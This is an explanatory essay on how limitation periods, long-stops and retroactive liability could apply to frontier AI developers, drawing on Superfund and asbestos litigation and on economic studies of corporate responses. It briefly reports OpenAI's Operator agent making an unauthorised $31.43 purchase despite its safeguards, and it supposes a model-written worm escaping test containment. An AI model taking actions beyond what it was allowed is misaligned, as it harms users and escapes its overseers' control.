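# Limitation periods and retroactive liability for frontier AI developers

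## How the law decides when a developer's exposure ends

A limitation period is the time a claimant has to sue, counted from the injury or from its discovery. Most legal systems set one for nearly every kind of private claim. Together with a few related rules, these periods determine how long a company can be held liable for something it did. Courts apply the rules mostly to road accidents, unpaid debts and defective goods, but the same rules cover frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators have also begun to write periods specifically for AI. Supporters of long periods argue that a company will take more care today if it expects to answer for a harm many years later. Whether it will depends on the law and on how companies make decisions.

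### One release and several deadlines

Suppose a developer releases a model in 2027. A clinic builds it into the software that sets drug doses, and in 2031 a wrong dose damages a patient's kidneys. The doctors attribute the damage to the patient's illness, but in 2034 an audit traces it to the model. The patient sues the developer in 2036. Whether the patient has sued in time depends on which date the law counts from.

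| Rule | Clock starts | Last date to sue | Suit in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years from injury | 2031 | 2034 | Too late |
| Four years from discovery | 2034 | 2038 | In time |
| Ten-year long-stop from release | March 2027 | March 2037 | In time |

Under the three-year rule, the patient's time ran out in the year the audit found the cause. A discovery rule avoids that result by starting the clock when the claimant knew, or should have known, of the harm and its cause. The clock can therefore start before the claimant actually knows. If the clinic had written to its patients about dosing errors in 2032 and this patient had ignored the letter, a court could start the four-year period in 2032, and the 2036 suit would fall in its last months.

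It can take a long time to discover that AI contributed to a harm. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that if a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. Under a discovery rule alone, such a claim might never expire.

This is why legislatures often add a long-stop, which American lawyers call a statute of repose. It sets a final deadline counted from the defendant's act, such as a product's sale, whether or not anyone has yet been harmed. A claimant normally has to meet both deadlines, so the patient above would have until March 2037, not 2038. If the audit had come in 2038, the claim would have expired a year before the patient knew of it, and if the wrong dose had been given that year, the claim would have expired before the injury. A long-stop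 also needs a date for the act, and developers often revise models that customers are already using, so the patient's lawyer would try to count from a later version.

Tolling pauses the limitation period, for example while the claimant is a child. If the patient was 11 in 2031, a three-year period with tolling would start on the patient's eighteenth birthday in 2038 and end in 2041. A long-stop usually keeps running during tolling. In this example it would expire while the patient was still a minor, so a parent would have to sue on the child's behalf before March 2037.

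Legislatures can also change the rules after the event. Suppose that in 2032 a state makes developers strictly liable for dosing errors, that is, liable without proof of fault, and applies the law to models already on the market. The developer then faces retroactive liability, meaning liability under a new law for conduct that predates it. Revival, by contrast, reopens claims whose limitation period has already run out, and it need not change what counts as a wrong. Under the three-year rule the patient's claim expired in 2034, but if the legislature opened a two-year window for expired injury claims in 2035, the 2036 suit could go ahead.

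Regulators also face time limits. The look-back window is the period of past conduct that a claimant or authority may still act on. If an authority with a five-year window opened a case in 2036, it could penalise the developer for keeping the model on sale in 2031 but not for releasing it in 2027.

Voidness applies to transactions and does not require anyone to have been injured. Suppose the developer bought a smaller laboratory in 2026, used its code to build the model, and never obtained a government approval that the purchase required. If the law makes such a purchase void, it had no legal effect from the start, and a court in 2036 could find that the developer never owned the code. The developer could then lose the code and whatever it had built on the assumption of owning it, rather than only having to pay damages.

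Throughout these years the developer's accounts would probably have shown no liability. From 2031 it had a latent liability, meaning one it had already incurred but nobody had yet claimed, and nobody knew of it until 2034. The patient's injury is also a long-tail harm, meaning one that appears or is traced to its cause years after the act.

### Why the law sets time limits

Lawyers usually give three reasons for cutting off claims, and the kidney patient's case gives each of them something to work on.

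Evidence is lost over time. By 2036, the engineers who tested the model in early 2027 may work elsewhere, the developer may have deleted its test records, and it may no longer be possible to run the model as it was on release day. This hurts both sides, because neither can then show which tests the developer ran or skipped. Longer limitation periods partly offset the problem, because a company that is exposed for ten years has some reason to keep the records that would clear it, while a company whose exposure ends after three years has little reason to keep them that long.

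Limitation periods also provide certainty. A company, its insurers and any potential buyer need to know at some point what the company owes. If it has a latent liability of unknown size, they have to guess, and insurers may refuse to cover it.

Time limits also push claimants to act promptly, which benefits people other than the defendant. A suit soon after the injury in 2031 might have led the developer to correct the model, or the clinic to stop using it, five years earlier than the 2036 suit did. But time limits can't hurry a patient who doesn't know there is anything to sue about because the doctors attribute the injury to the illness. This is the whole argument for a discovery rule. Time limits also can't hurry someone who hasn't been injured yet, so only concerns about evidence and certainty can justify a long-stop.

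### What developers already face

None of this requires a new AI statute. In common-law countries, people and companies owe reasonable care to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that a developer that is careless in developing, storing or releasing a system may therefore have to pay if the system causes physical harm or property damage. In one of their examples, a company's researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm during testing. The worm escapes through a flaw in the containment measures and damages millions of machines, whose owners could then sue the company.

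How far strict liability reaches is less settled. It exists for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, but courts are reluctant to lengthen the list. Product liability law is stricter than ordinary negligence in many American states, but it applies only to products, and US courts have typically treated standalone software as a service, according to *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a policy report from Americans for Responsible Innovation.

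In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil calls negligence the only route to liability clearly open under current law, and a narrow one. Weil notes that after a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil expects courts to treat developers the same way, so a company that ran the standard tests before a release would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Van der Merwe and colleagues are more hopeful about negligence, noting that a company that ignores safety standards common in its industry will often lose, even where no regulation required it to follow them. Both positions imply that a developer is safest doing what its competitors do, and they differ mainly over whether the competitors do enough.

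The difficulty of relying on old evidence is a stronger reason for short limitation periods in negligence claims than in strict liability claims. In a negligence trial in 2036, the court would have to reconstruct what a reasonable developer would have done in March 2027, in a field where good practice can change within months. Under strict liability, the court could skip that inquiry and decide only whether the model caused the injury.

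In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy brought 12 suits against OpenAI over ChatGPT into one coordinated proceeding. The original petition covered eight of them, and the court received notices of the other four in January. The petition alleges that OpenAI designed and sold ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing and failed to warn users of its risks. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected to work through terabytes of stored data, which suggests that records of a model's behavior can be plentiful, at least while the company keeps them.

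By 1 December the coordinated group had grown to 33 suits, most of them alleging negligence, strict product liability and wrongful death (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). OpenAI argues in court filings that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside product liability law. Eight state attorneys general filed separate complaints on 14 October, mainly over the company's claims about its products' safety (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

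Time limits need not be an obstacle in cases like these when the harm and its suspected cause are discovered together. The family named in the Focal's headline lost a 15-year-old son in April 2026 and sued six months later, in October, which would satisfy every rule in the table above. The limits start to matter when the harm is slow to appear or hard to trace.

### When a distant liability changes a decision today

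A long period of exposure to liability can let an injured person recover money and give the developer a reason to take care beforehand. Compensation requires a defendant that can pay when the judgment comes. Deterrence requires more than that, and four conditions have to hold, because a developer that makes its decisions in 2027 would not pay until 2036 or later.

Liability fully deters a developer only if the company expects to exist, and to be able to pay, when damages come due. A defendant that cannot pay the damages a court would award is judgment-proof, and the threat of those damages deters it only weakly. Consider a developer worth $50 billion whose model could cause $500 billion of harm. A precaution that would cut the harm to $100 billion saves the public $400 billion but saves the company nothing, since it loses everything in either case. Weil makes this point about catastrophes,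 as do van der Merwe and colleagues, who would fill the gap with regulation before the harm. Weil would have courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse, so that the company pays for the risk it ran while it still can. By Weil's reckoning, this works only if near misses greatly outnumber catastrophes. With 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum, but with ten they probably could not deter the worst risks.

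Time makes the problem worse, because what matters is the assets the developer has in 2036. By then it may have failed, or sold its business and left the old company empty. Litigation adds more delay. Van der Merwe and colleagues put the gap between filing a claim and final judgment at several years in many cases and sometimes decades, so a suit filed in 2036 could end in the 2040s. Insolvency is also a plausible risk in this industry. After the eight states sued, Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on a blog that tracks AI litigation, raised bankruptcy as a possibility for OpenAI and compared the new suits to a $16.7 billion settlement with Facebook. The post is not an estimate of OpenAI's finances, but managers who thought their company might not survive the decade would have little reason to fear a judgment in the next one.

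Solvency is not enough, because decision-makers must also give weight to distant costs. Those who approve a release in March 2027 may have left by 2036, with their bonuses paid and their shares sold. A company that discounts the future heavily will treat even a large judgment nine years off as a small sum. Competition adds to the problem. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that one developer's careless practices can weaken the others' incentives to be careful, and Weil concedes that a winner-take-all race could distort decisions in ways that liability does not correct. Insurance could help, since a premium due in 2027 brings part of the 2036 cost into the present, but only if insurers can price the risk. That would take better methods of evaluating models than Weil thought available.

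The company must also still be able to reduce the hazard. In early 2027 it can test for longer, add safeguards or hold the model back. After the release, a company that runs the model on its own servers can correct or withdraw it until the day of the injury, but one that has published the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, cannot recall the copies. A law passed in 2032 is therefore too late to change the release, though it may still lead the developer to warn the clinic or fix the dosing error for other patients.

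Sometimes no adequate precaution exists at any date. Haykel describes OpenAI's Operator, an experimental agent that could act on websites. The company had built in safeguards against purchases without permission, but the agent still spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs. When the best available safeguards fall short, a developer can reduce the risk only by delaying or abandoning the release, and to make it do so, the cost of exposure has to exceed everything it would earn.

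Finally, the decision-makers must foresee the rule. An unexpected retroactive law passed in 2032 can compensate the patient, but it cannot have made anyone more careful in 2027. However, a developer that has seen legislatures pass retroactive laws for other industries may allow for the chance that they will do so again. Courts can have a similar effect without a new statute, because a ruling that settles an open question of common law normally applies to earlier events. If a court decided in 2030 that a chatbot is a product, stricter product liability law could apply to a model released in 2027. OpenAI is contesting that question in San Francisco, so any developer planning a release now has notice that the courts may rule against its interests.

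## Superfund: liability for waste dumped before the law existed

The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA) is a well-known American example of retroactive liability. Congress passed it in December 1980 to deal with abandoned waste sites. Most people call it Superfund, after the trust fund that pays for a cleanup when the polluter has vanished or has no money. The act made companies pay to clean up waste they had dumped years earlier, often legally.

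### Who pays, and how much

Superfund's liability section, in the U.S. Code title *The Public Health and Welfare*, makes four groups liable: the present owners and operators of a contaminated site, anyone who owned or operated it when the waste went in, companies that arranged for others to dispose of their waste there, and transporters that chose the site. They owe the government the cost of the cleanup with interest, plus damages for harm to natural resources such as rivers. A company that defies a cleanup order without good cause can owe up to three times the government's costs in addition to the costs themselves.

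The act does not compensate neighbors who fell ill. An earlier Senate bill had provisions on personal injury, but Congress dropped them in the compromise that got the act passed, so injured people have to sue under state law.

Liability is strict. A defendant escapes if an act of God, an act of war or an unconnected third party was the sole cause of the damage, and in the last case it must also show that it took due care. Otherwise care is no defense. *U.S. v. Monsanto Co* (1988), decided by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, involved two landowners who had rented four acres near Columbia, South Carolina, to a chemical company for $200 a month, they said for storing raw materials and finished products. A waste business run by the same people later stacked more than 7,000 drums there. The drums rusted, their contents mixed, and in 1977 a toxic cloud put 12 firefighters in hospital.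 The landowners said they had not known about the waste before that year and had never inspected the site. The court held them liable because they had owned the land when the waste arrived.

Liability is also usually joint and several, so the government can collect the whole bill from any one liable party, which can then sue the others for their shares. The act permits but does not require this, and courts impose it when nobody can divide the harm. Three companies that had sent waste to the South Carolina site, including Monsanto, wanted to pay according to the volume each had sent. The judges refused, reasoning that a few pints of one chemical, badly mixed, can do more damage than a million gallons of another. The government had to show only that each company had sent waste to the site and that similar substances were there, not that the company's own waste had leaked. The judges assumed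 that Congress had left out a stricter causation test because it knew that nobody could trace leaked chemicals back to their source.

The bill in that case was $1,813,624, and 12 other waste producers had already settled. Judge Widener agreed that the defendants were jointly liable but objected to leaving the division of costs for a later lawsuit. Widener warned that a small company that had sent a few gallons of fairly harmless liquid might have to pay for everything first and go out of business while waiting for the others to pay their shares.

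The limitation period for the government's claim runs from the cleanup rather than the dumping. Under amendments from 1986, the government has three years to sue after it finishes a short-term removal of waste, or six years after construction starts on a permanent cleanup. The act has no long-stop, so a company can't escape liability by waiting.

Congress at first allowed a licensed waste facility's liability to pass to a federal fund if the facility had followed the rules, closed properly and gone through up to five years of monitoring without signs of a leak. In 1986, Congress repealed the tax meant to pay for monitoring closed sites.

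### Dumping that was lawful at the time

The Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Northeastern Pharmaceutical & Chemical Co* (1986) concerned a company that made a disinfectant in Verona, Missouri. In July 1971 its vice-president, John Lee, approved a plan to bury waste on a nearby farm, and two men dumped about 85 drums into a trench. The company stopped production in January 1972, sold its assets in 1974, paid its debts and gave the rest to its shareholders. In October 1979 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) received an anonymous tip. Its investigators dug up 13 badly decayed drums and found high concentrations of dioxin, a very toxic by-product, in their samples.

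The government sued in August 1980, four months before Congress passed CERCLA, and added claims under the new act in 1982. The trial court held Lee, the company, its president, and the man who had hauled the drums jointly and severally liable. On appeal, the defendants argued that the act could not apply to conduct from the early 1970s that had been neither negligent nor unlawful.

The act does not state that it is retroactive, and American courts normally presume that a statute is not. The Eighth Circuit nevertheless found that Congress clearly intended it to be. It pointed to the past-tense verbs in the liability section, which covers people who "arranged" for disposal or "accepted" waste, and reasoned that a law about abandoned dumps would achieve little if it ignored the people who had filled them. The court also let the government recover money spent on the farm before the act took effect.

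By the mid-1990s, 22 federal courts had considered whether the act applied to earlier dumping, and none had refused to apply it. A federal judge in Alabama then refused, in a case where the chemical company Olin had already agreed to pay. The Eleventh Circuit reversed that ruling in *United States v. Olin Corp* (1997). The court pointed out that the act gave former owners of waste sites 180 days from December 1980 to report them or lose their defenses, which would have been pointless if former owners faced no liability. It also noted that Congress had expressly barred claims for natural-resource damage that occurred wholly before the act, but had put no such limit on cleanup costs.

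The Fourth Circuit answered the complaint that the dumping was legal by saying that the companies had profited from cheap disposal that may have been "technically 'legal'" but whose dangers were foreseeable. The judges also rejected the constitutional challenges, partly because they saw the act as a way to recover costs and denied that Congress had meant it as a punitive deterrent.

This defense of the act does not depend on changing anyone's behavior, since it was too late to prevent the burial of drums in 1971. The act could still lead companies to clean up old sites before they leaked further. It also made companies strictly liable for future dumping, as any new liability law would. Its retroactive part could affect other conduct only by leading companies to expect more retroactive laws.

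### Expecting the next retroactive law

The Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow made the case for that last effect in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). He argued that uncertainty about future law is much like uncertainty about markets or the weather. A government that compensates people for flood losses encourages them to build too much on flood plains, because they ignore the part of the loss it will cover. By the same reasoning, a government that shields companies from new laws encourages them to invest too much in activities that may turn out to be harmful.

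*Transition Policy* (Kaplow, 2003) explains why a new law that exempts nobody may still be too lenient if it applies only from the day it passes. Suppose a company could earn $10 million a year from a new solvent that it believes has a one-in-five chance of poisoning groundwater and causing $80 million of harm a year. The expected harm is $16 million a year, so the public would be better off without the solvent. Regulators will need five years to find out whether it is harmful. If the company expects any new law to apply only from the day it passes, it will sell the solvent, because it can earn $50 million in those five years without paying for any harm done during them. If it expects the law to cover those years too, its expected bill of $80 million exceeds its earnings, and it will hold back.

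If a $3 million test could show before launch whether the solvent is harmful, the company would also pay for it, since there is a four-in-five chance that the solvent is harmless and the company can safely earn the $50 million. Under the forward-looking law, the company would gain nothing during those five years from knowing early.

Kaplow limited the argument to hazards that existed from the start but that regulators discovered late. If a product becomes harmful only because the world changes, charging its maker for earlier years discourages production that hurt nobody. Kaplow's example is a device that interferes with a technology invented later. For a frontier developer, the argument would cover a flaw already in the model on release day, but not a danger that arises only when, say, hospitals start using a kind of equipment that did not exist at the time. Kaplow also assumed that the new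 law is good. Companies that expect bad laws or confiscation will invest less in useful things too.

Kaplow's argument requires only that a company attach some probability to having to pay, so Lee didn't need to predict in 1971 that Congress would impose strict, joint liability for buried drums nine years later. But the incentive shrinks with the probability. If the solvent maker sees only one chance in four that a legislature will impose retroactive liability, the expected bill falls from $80 million to $20 million, and the company sells. A low estimate would usually be reasonable, because American courts presume that statutes aren't retroactive. Kaplow assumed for the analysis that everyone knows the government's policy in advance and that the government sticks to it, but conceded that people, individuals more often than firms, may misjudge risks. In such cases Kaplow preferred compulsory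 insurance to relief, because a properly priced premium would make a company account for a risk it had failed to notice.

Companies can foresee this kind of liability more easily now than in 1971, because CERCLA openly gives the EPA power to add substances to the list that triggers it. In 2024 the agency used this power to list PFOA and PFOS, two of the long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS, which manufacturers had used for decades in products such as stain repellents and firefighting foam. The listing took effect that July and applies to old contamination as well as new. Industry groups challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington, and in September 2025 the agency, by then under a new administration, announced that it would keep the listing. The agency says it does not intend to pursue farmers, water utilities or local fire departments, but that policy does not stop companies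 from suing them for a share of the costs. A company that dumped PFOA in 1995 could have foreseen that a new listing might make it liable, but not which chemical the agency would choose or when.

The other main objection is that companies that relied on the law and obeyed it should not have to pay for having done so. Kaplow called this circular, because people can reasonably expect protection from new laws only if governments usually provide it. That is a fair reply to a company that merely hoped the law would stay the same. It is a weaker reply to someone who had no practical way to respond to the risk, or who pays because the people who profited are gone. The Missouri company's shareholders, for example, had received their money six years before the act.

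Steven Shavell (2008) offered a different reason for caution. He argued that legal rules should change less readily when companies have already spent money complying with them, because that spending reduces what society gains from a new rule. If a factory already has a filter that removes most of a pollutant, for instance, a slightly better one may cost more than the extra cleanliness is worth. This is a good argument for letting existing plants keep their equipment, but a weaker one against billing companies for damage already done, which does not require them to replace anything.

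Retroactive liability can also weaken a company's incentive to prevent future accidents. *Retroactive Liability or the Public Purse?* (Boyd and Kunreuther 1997) shows this by comparing charging firms for old pollution with paying for the cleanup out of public money. Suppose a company has $100 million in assets and a one-in-ten chance of an accident that would cost $100 million. Halving that chance would cost $3 million and save the company $5 million in expected losses, so the precaution is worth taking. An $80 million bill for waste it buried 20 years ago would leave it only $20 million to lose. The same precaution would then save it only $1 million, so it would no longer be worth the $3 million. If taxpayers had paid for the old cleanup, the company would still have had enough at stake to take the precaution.

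In *Retroactive Liability and Future Risk*, a related paper on leaking underground fuel tanks, Boyd and Kunreuther found some theoretical support for public financing of cleanups but judged the existing scheme flawed in practice. Their result is compatible with Kaplow's because companies that expect a retroactive law may take more care before it passes, while companies nearly bankrupted by one may take less care afterwards. A very large retroactive liability could therefore make the industry that bears it more dangerous for a while, even if it made other industries more cautious.

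### Did liability change what polluters did?

Nobody can observe what companies would have dumped in the 1970s if they had expected CERCLA, so economists have studied how companies handle waste in places with different liability rules.

Many states passed their own versions of Superfund, some with strict liability and some without. Alberini and Austin (2002), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, compared unintended releases of pollution in each state from 1987 to 1995 with its liability rule and the year the rule was adopted. This comparison can mislead because a state with a long record of bad spills has more reason to pass a tough law. It might then cut its serious spills from 100 a year to 80 and still look worse than a cleaner state that had 60 and never changed its law.

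Alberini and Austin tried several ways to account for the possibility that states adopt strict liability because of their spills. Fixed effects compare each state with its own past, which removes lasting differences between states but doesn't rule out that a state toughened its law because its spills were getting worse. Instrumental variables use something that affects whether a state adopts strict liability but has no separate effect on spills. An endogenous switching model estimates which states adopt the rule together with how serious spills are under each rule. Strict liability appeared to reduce the seriousness of spills only after Alberini and Austin explicitly modeled the states' choice of law. Modeling that choice is sensible, but the finding then depends on how well the model captures why legislatures act.

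They also found signs that under strict liability companies moved their riskier processes to smaller firms, by spinning them off or contracting them out. Small firms are more often judgment-proof, so the risk remains but there is less money to pay for the harm. The practice appeared to be widespread, so part of any fall in spills at large companies could be due to spills moving to smaller firms. Large companies have since used spin-offs to separate themselves from disease claims as well.

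Federal appeals courts long disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for a subsidiary's pollution under CERCLA. Some required only that the parent had the power to control the subsidiary, others that it had actually controlled it, and others that it had abused the corporate form, for example by using the subsidiary for fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the first two tests. Since then, a parent has had to pay only if it abused the corporate form or ran the polluting plant itself.

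Akey and Appel (2018), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the ruling as a natural experiment. Using plant-level reports to the EPA from 1994 to 2003, they compared subsidiaries in regions where parents had just gained protection with subsidiaries in regions where parents already had it. Over the five years after the ruling, ground pollution, the kind CERCLA mainly targets, rose by nearly 10% among subsidiaries of newly protected parents relative to the others. The increase was similar for chemicals known to harm people. Plants without a parent company showed no such change, so a regional economic upturn is an unlikely explanation.

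Output and employment barely changed, so higher production does not explain the plants' extra pollution. The plants were less likely to improve their processes to prevent pollution, by about 12% to 25% of the average rate. The effects were largest where the subsidiary was close to insolvency, and so where the parent's money had mattered most. Shares in the parents with the most subsidiaries in affected regions rose about 1.5% more than expected around the oral argument.

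The plants report their own emissions, which is a weakness, although the EPA checks the figures and can fine companies for errors. Otherwise this is better evidence than the state comparison, because a court changed the rule for everyone at once and the plants had no say in which region's rule they started from. It also bears on whether companies care about distant costs, because the managers were reacting to bills that might have been many years away. Cleanups under the act can take decades. The one at Love Canal, the New York disaster that prompted the act, took 21 years and cost $400 million. Neither study tests Kaplow's claim that companies prepare for laws that haven't passed yet, because both concern waste that companies handled under liability rules they could already look up.

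### The insurers leave

Congress had counted on insurance to make companies pay in advance for long-term cleanup risks. A 1976 waste law required waste facilities to prove that they could pay for accidents, with at least $3 million of coverage per event for gradual leaks. CERCLA was meant to extend such requirements to the companies that produced the waste.

By 1983, at least a dozen insurers sold pollution cover directly and more than 40 shared the risks through a pool, according to Katzman (1987), *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance*. By the end of 1984, London's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had left the market. About eight pollution insurers remained worldwide, most of them covering small sites such as gas stations and dry cleaners. By the summer of 1986, only one offered cover for gradual pollution. Congress twice had to postpone the 1976 law's insurance requirement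 because hardly any insurers would sell the cover.

Some of the causes had little to do with liability law. Insurers had set low premiums because they expected high interest earnings. Then interest rates fell, and insurers also lost heavily on satellites and oil rigs. But Katzman also found that the premiums collected in 1983 came to only about a third of the losses insurers would eventually face, largely because they had misjudged the courts. Judges were reading older policies to cover pollution that the insurers thought they had excluded. Katzman considered joint and several liability the largest obstacle, because an insurer could inspect its own client's plant but not those of the other companies whose share the client might have to pay.

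The policies gave companies only a weak incentive to be careful. They covered claims made during the year, whatever the date of the pollution, so premiums depended heavily on what a company had done decades before. A careful company with a bad history paid more than a reckless new one, and Katzman worried that this would help fly-by-night operators undercut established companies. Still, a premium tied to old waste could reward a company for cleaning up a dump before the waste reached anyone's well. Katzman thought contracts of more than ten years would bring premiums closer to the risks a company was creating at the time.

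### A discovery rule that stops at the long-stop

People living near a dump had to rely on state law, where limitation periods traditionally ran for three to five years after an accident. But a chemical can take years to reach a well and decades more to cause a cancer. Katzman counted more than 40 states that had adopted some form of discovery rule, but a few legislatures had deliberately kept the old rule. In 1986 Congress added a federal discovery rule to CERCLA for state-law suits over injury or property damage from hazardous substances. It postpones the start of any state limitation period that would otherwise begin sooner.

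The rule left open how it affects a state long-stop. CTS, an electronics manufacturer, sold a plant in Asheville, North Carolina, in 1987. In 2009 landowners there learned that their well water was contaminated, and they sued CTS in 2011. North Carolina barred such suits ten years after the defendant's last act, so the deadline had passed in 1997, 12 years before they learned of the contamination.

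In *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled seven to two for the company. The majority held that the federal rule changes when a state's limitation period starts but does not affect its long-stop. Congress had mentioned only limitation periods, although the expert group whose 1982 report led to the provision had recommended that states repeal both kinds of deadline. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, argued that the result rewards a polluter for hiding contamination until the ten years are up.

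A company's liability to the government for cleaning up its waste therefore has no long-stop, while its liability to a neighbor for the same waste can end before the neighbor has reason to test the water, in a state like North Carolina. In 2022, Congress set aside that state's long-stop for people exposed to contaminated water at Camp Lejeune, a Marine base in North Carolina, and gave them two years to sue the federal government over water they had drunk as far back as 1953.

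## Asbestos and other slow diseases: how firms respond to claims decades away

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists heat, and for most of the twentieth century manufacturers put it into pipe insulation, brake linings and cement sheets. Workers who breathe in the dust feel nothing at the time, but the fibers stay in the body and decades later can scar the lungs or cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs or abdomen. Mesothelioma usually appears 20 to 50 years after first exposure, and most patients die within two years of diagnosis. Americans have been suing over asbestos for more than half a century, so there is a long record of how companies respond when they learn that claims will keep arriving for decades.

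### From exposure to a bankruptcy trust

If an insulation worker first handled asbestos in 1955 and fell ill in 1990, a three-year period counted from exposure would have ended 32 years before the first symptom. In *Urie v. Thompson* (1949), the US Supreme Court instead counted the three years for railroad workers from the time the disease showed itself. Tom Urie had breathed silica dust on steam locomotives for about 30 years and sued in 1941, the year after lung disease forced him to stop work. Some states took much longer to do the same for asbestos. Until 1986, New York counted from the last exposure. That year, its legislature adopted a discovery rule and revived expired claims over asbestos and four other substances for one year.

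In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers strictly liable for failing to warn Clarence Borel, who had installed their insulation since 1936. Under strict liability and a discovery rule, sales from the 1940s could lead to lawsuits in the 1980s. Gormley and Matsa (2011) note in *Growing Out of Trouble?* that the medical dangers of asbestos were known as early as the 1920s, so the manufacturers had less excuse than many of the companies held liable under Superfund.

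Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. It was still solvent, but it faced about 16,500 lawsuits and expected tens of thousands more. Chapter 11 of American bankruptcy law halts lawsuits against a company and lets it keep operating while it reorganizes its debts. The court confirmed a reorganization plan in 1986, and in 1988 a trust took over the asbestos claims, leaving the company to continue in business free of the lawsuits. The trust had assets worth roughly $2.5 billion, including cash, insurance money, bonds and half the company's shares.

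The Manville asbestos trust had nearly run out of cash by 1990, and the courts suspended most payments while lawyers renegotiated its terms. From 1995 it paid 10% of the value it assigned to each claim, and in 2001 it cut the share to 5%. A family with a claim valued at $200,000 would then have received $10,000. The trust had too little money partly because nobody in 1986 could say how many people would fall ill over the next 40 years.

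In 1994 Congress amended the Bankruptcy Code, for asbestos only, to let a court permanently bar asbestos suits against a reorganized company. The company must fund a trust, someone must represent the people who have not yet fallen ill, and at least 75% of the voting claimants must agree. Dozens of companies have used this procedure. Gormley and Matsa cite estimates from the mid-2000s that asbestos suits had reached more than 8,400 defendants, bankrupted at least 85 of them and would eventually cost $200 billion to $265 billion. Weston (2026) reports in *North Carolina corporate legal battle takes significant turn for families affected by asbestos* that companies have set aside more than $30 billion for mesothelioma victims since 1980.

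The litigation may also have reduced the hazard. American use of asbestos peaked in 1973, the year of the Borel ruling, and had more than halved by 1980. But federal limits on asbestos dust in workplaces date from 1971, and regulators banned some uses during the 1970s, so nobody can credit the fall to lawsuits alone. The fall in use also didn't help people who had already breathed the dust.

### Leaving the dangerous work to small companies

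A company can avoid liability for a slow hazard by having a smaller firm handle it, as some companies seem to have done under state Superfund laws. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argue that companies have many chances to escape paying because disease appears long after exposure, and a strong reason to try because the eventual damages are large. When the smaller firm's workers fall ill 25 years later, they can sue only that firm, if it still exists.

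Ringleb and Wiggins tested whether companies were avoiding liability for slow diseases by examining how fast small companies entered each sector of the American economy between 1967 and 1980. Courts became more willing to hold companies liable for these diseases in the early 1970s, so avoidance should have made small firms multiply faster in the sectors where workers faced such hazards. Ringleb and Wiggins found that pattern and estimated that avoidance had increased the number of small companies in the whole economy by roughly 20%.

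A regression of this kind can show where small companies multiplied but not why. Big companies may have contracted out dangerous work partly to avoid inspections by the federal workplace safety agency, which Congress created in 1970. Whatever the reason, the workers breathed the same dust, and perhaps more of it if their new employer was judgment-proof.

Owners can also close the company before the diseases appear. In *Long-term Liability and the Choice of Liquidation*, Mason and Swanson (1996) note that claimants can collect only for damage that has already occurred. Until then, shareholders can take the money out, and once the company is wound up there is nobody to sue. Suppose the owners of a chemical plant could close it today and share out $40 million. If they keep it open, they will receive $15 million in dividends over the next 15 years and then own a business worth $50 million in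 today's money, with a 60% chance of losing all of it to claims. Staying open is worth $35 million to them on average, so they close the plant even though it would have earned more than its scrap value.

If $5 million of protective equipment would cut the chance of those claims from 60% to 10%, staying open would be worth $55 million, so the owners would buy the equipment and keep operating. Similarly, in simulations of Mason and Swanson's model, owners had the most reason to strip the company of assets where precautions did little good and where capital earned little by staying in the business. Distant liability therefore works best on companies that have both an effective precaution to take and future profits to protect.

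The legal scholar Mark Roe doubted that early liquidation would be common, because managers of large modern corporations rarely want to eliminate their own jobs. Mason and Swanson assumed that managers act only for shareholders, an assumption that is more realistic for a small firm run by its owner.

### Buying unrelated businesses

Managers who want to keep their jobs may instead make the company bigger. Gormley and Matsa studied what companies did after the Report on Carcinogens, a federal list of substances that American employers must monitor, revealed that a chemical their workers already handled could cause cancer. They used 121 chemicals added to the list from 1983 onward, and a government survey from 1981 to 1983 in which inspectors visited 4,490 workplaces and recorded every substance they saw workers exposed to.

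A company counted as affected if at least 7.5% of the workers in its industry had been exposed to a newly listed chemical. The study compared the 2,209 affected companies, in 106 industries, with 8,373 unaffected companies in similar lines of business for up to ten years before and after each listing. The two groups had looked alike before the listings. Claims for a slow disease take years to arrive, so the listings barely changed the companies' current income. Any change in behavior therefore probably came from the prospect of future claims.

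Affected companies grew, and within a few years they had about 10% more assets than comparable companies. Almost all the growth was in companies that were financially weak before the listing. Among the quarter closest to bankruptcy, affected companies increased their assets by 38% and their sales by 48% more than unaffected ones, while the safest quarter did not grow. Affected companies paid for the growth mostly by issuing shares rather than borrowing.

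At least 47% of the extra growth came from acquisitions, often of companies unrelated to the buyer's existing business. The acquired companies were 39% larger than those other buyers chose and brought in more cash relative to their size. Affected companies paid takeover premiums nearly 14 percentage points higher, and their share prices did worse when they announced the deals. Companies with weak shareholder oversight grew most, while those with strong oversight tended to pay out more to shareholders. Gormley and Matsa conclude that managers were partly protecting their own careers, since a larger and more varied company is more likely to survive a wave of claims.

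Some of the new investment might have gone into protecting workers, but sales rose about as much as assets, so safety equipment cannot explain most of it. The study does not directly measure whether companies stopped using the chemicals, and its exposure data describe industries rather than individual companies. Some workplaces may well have become safer, but the growth itself did not reduce the hazard.

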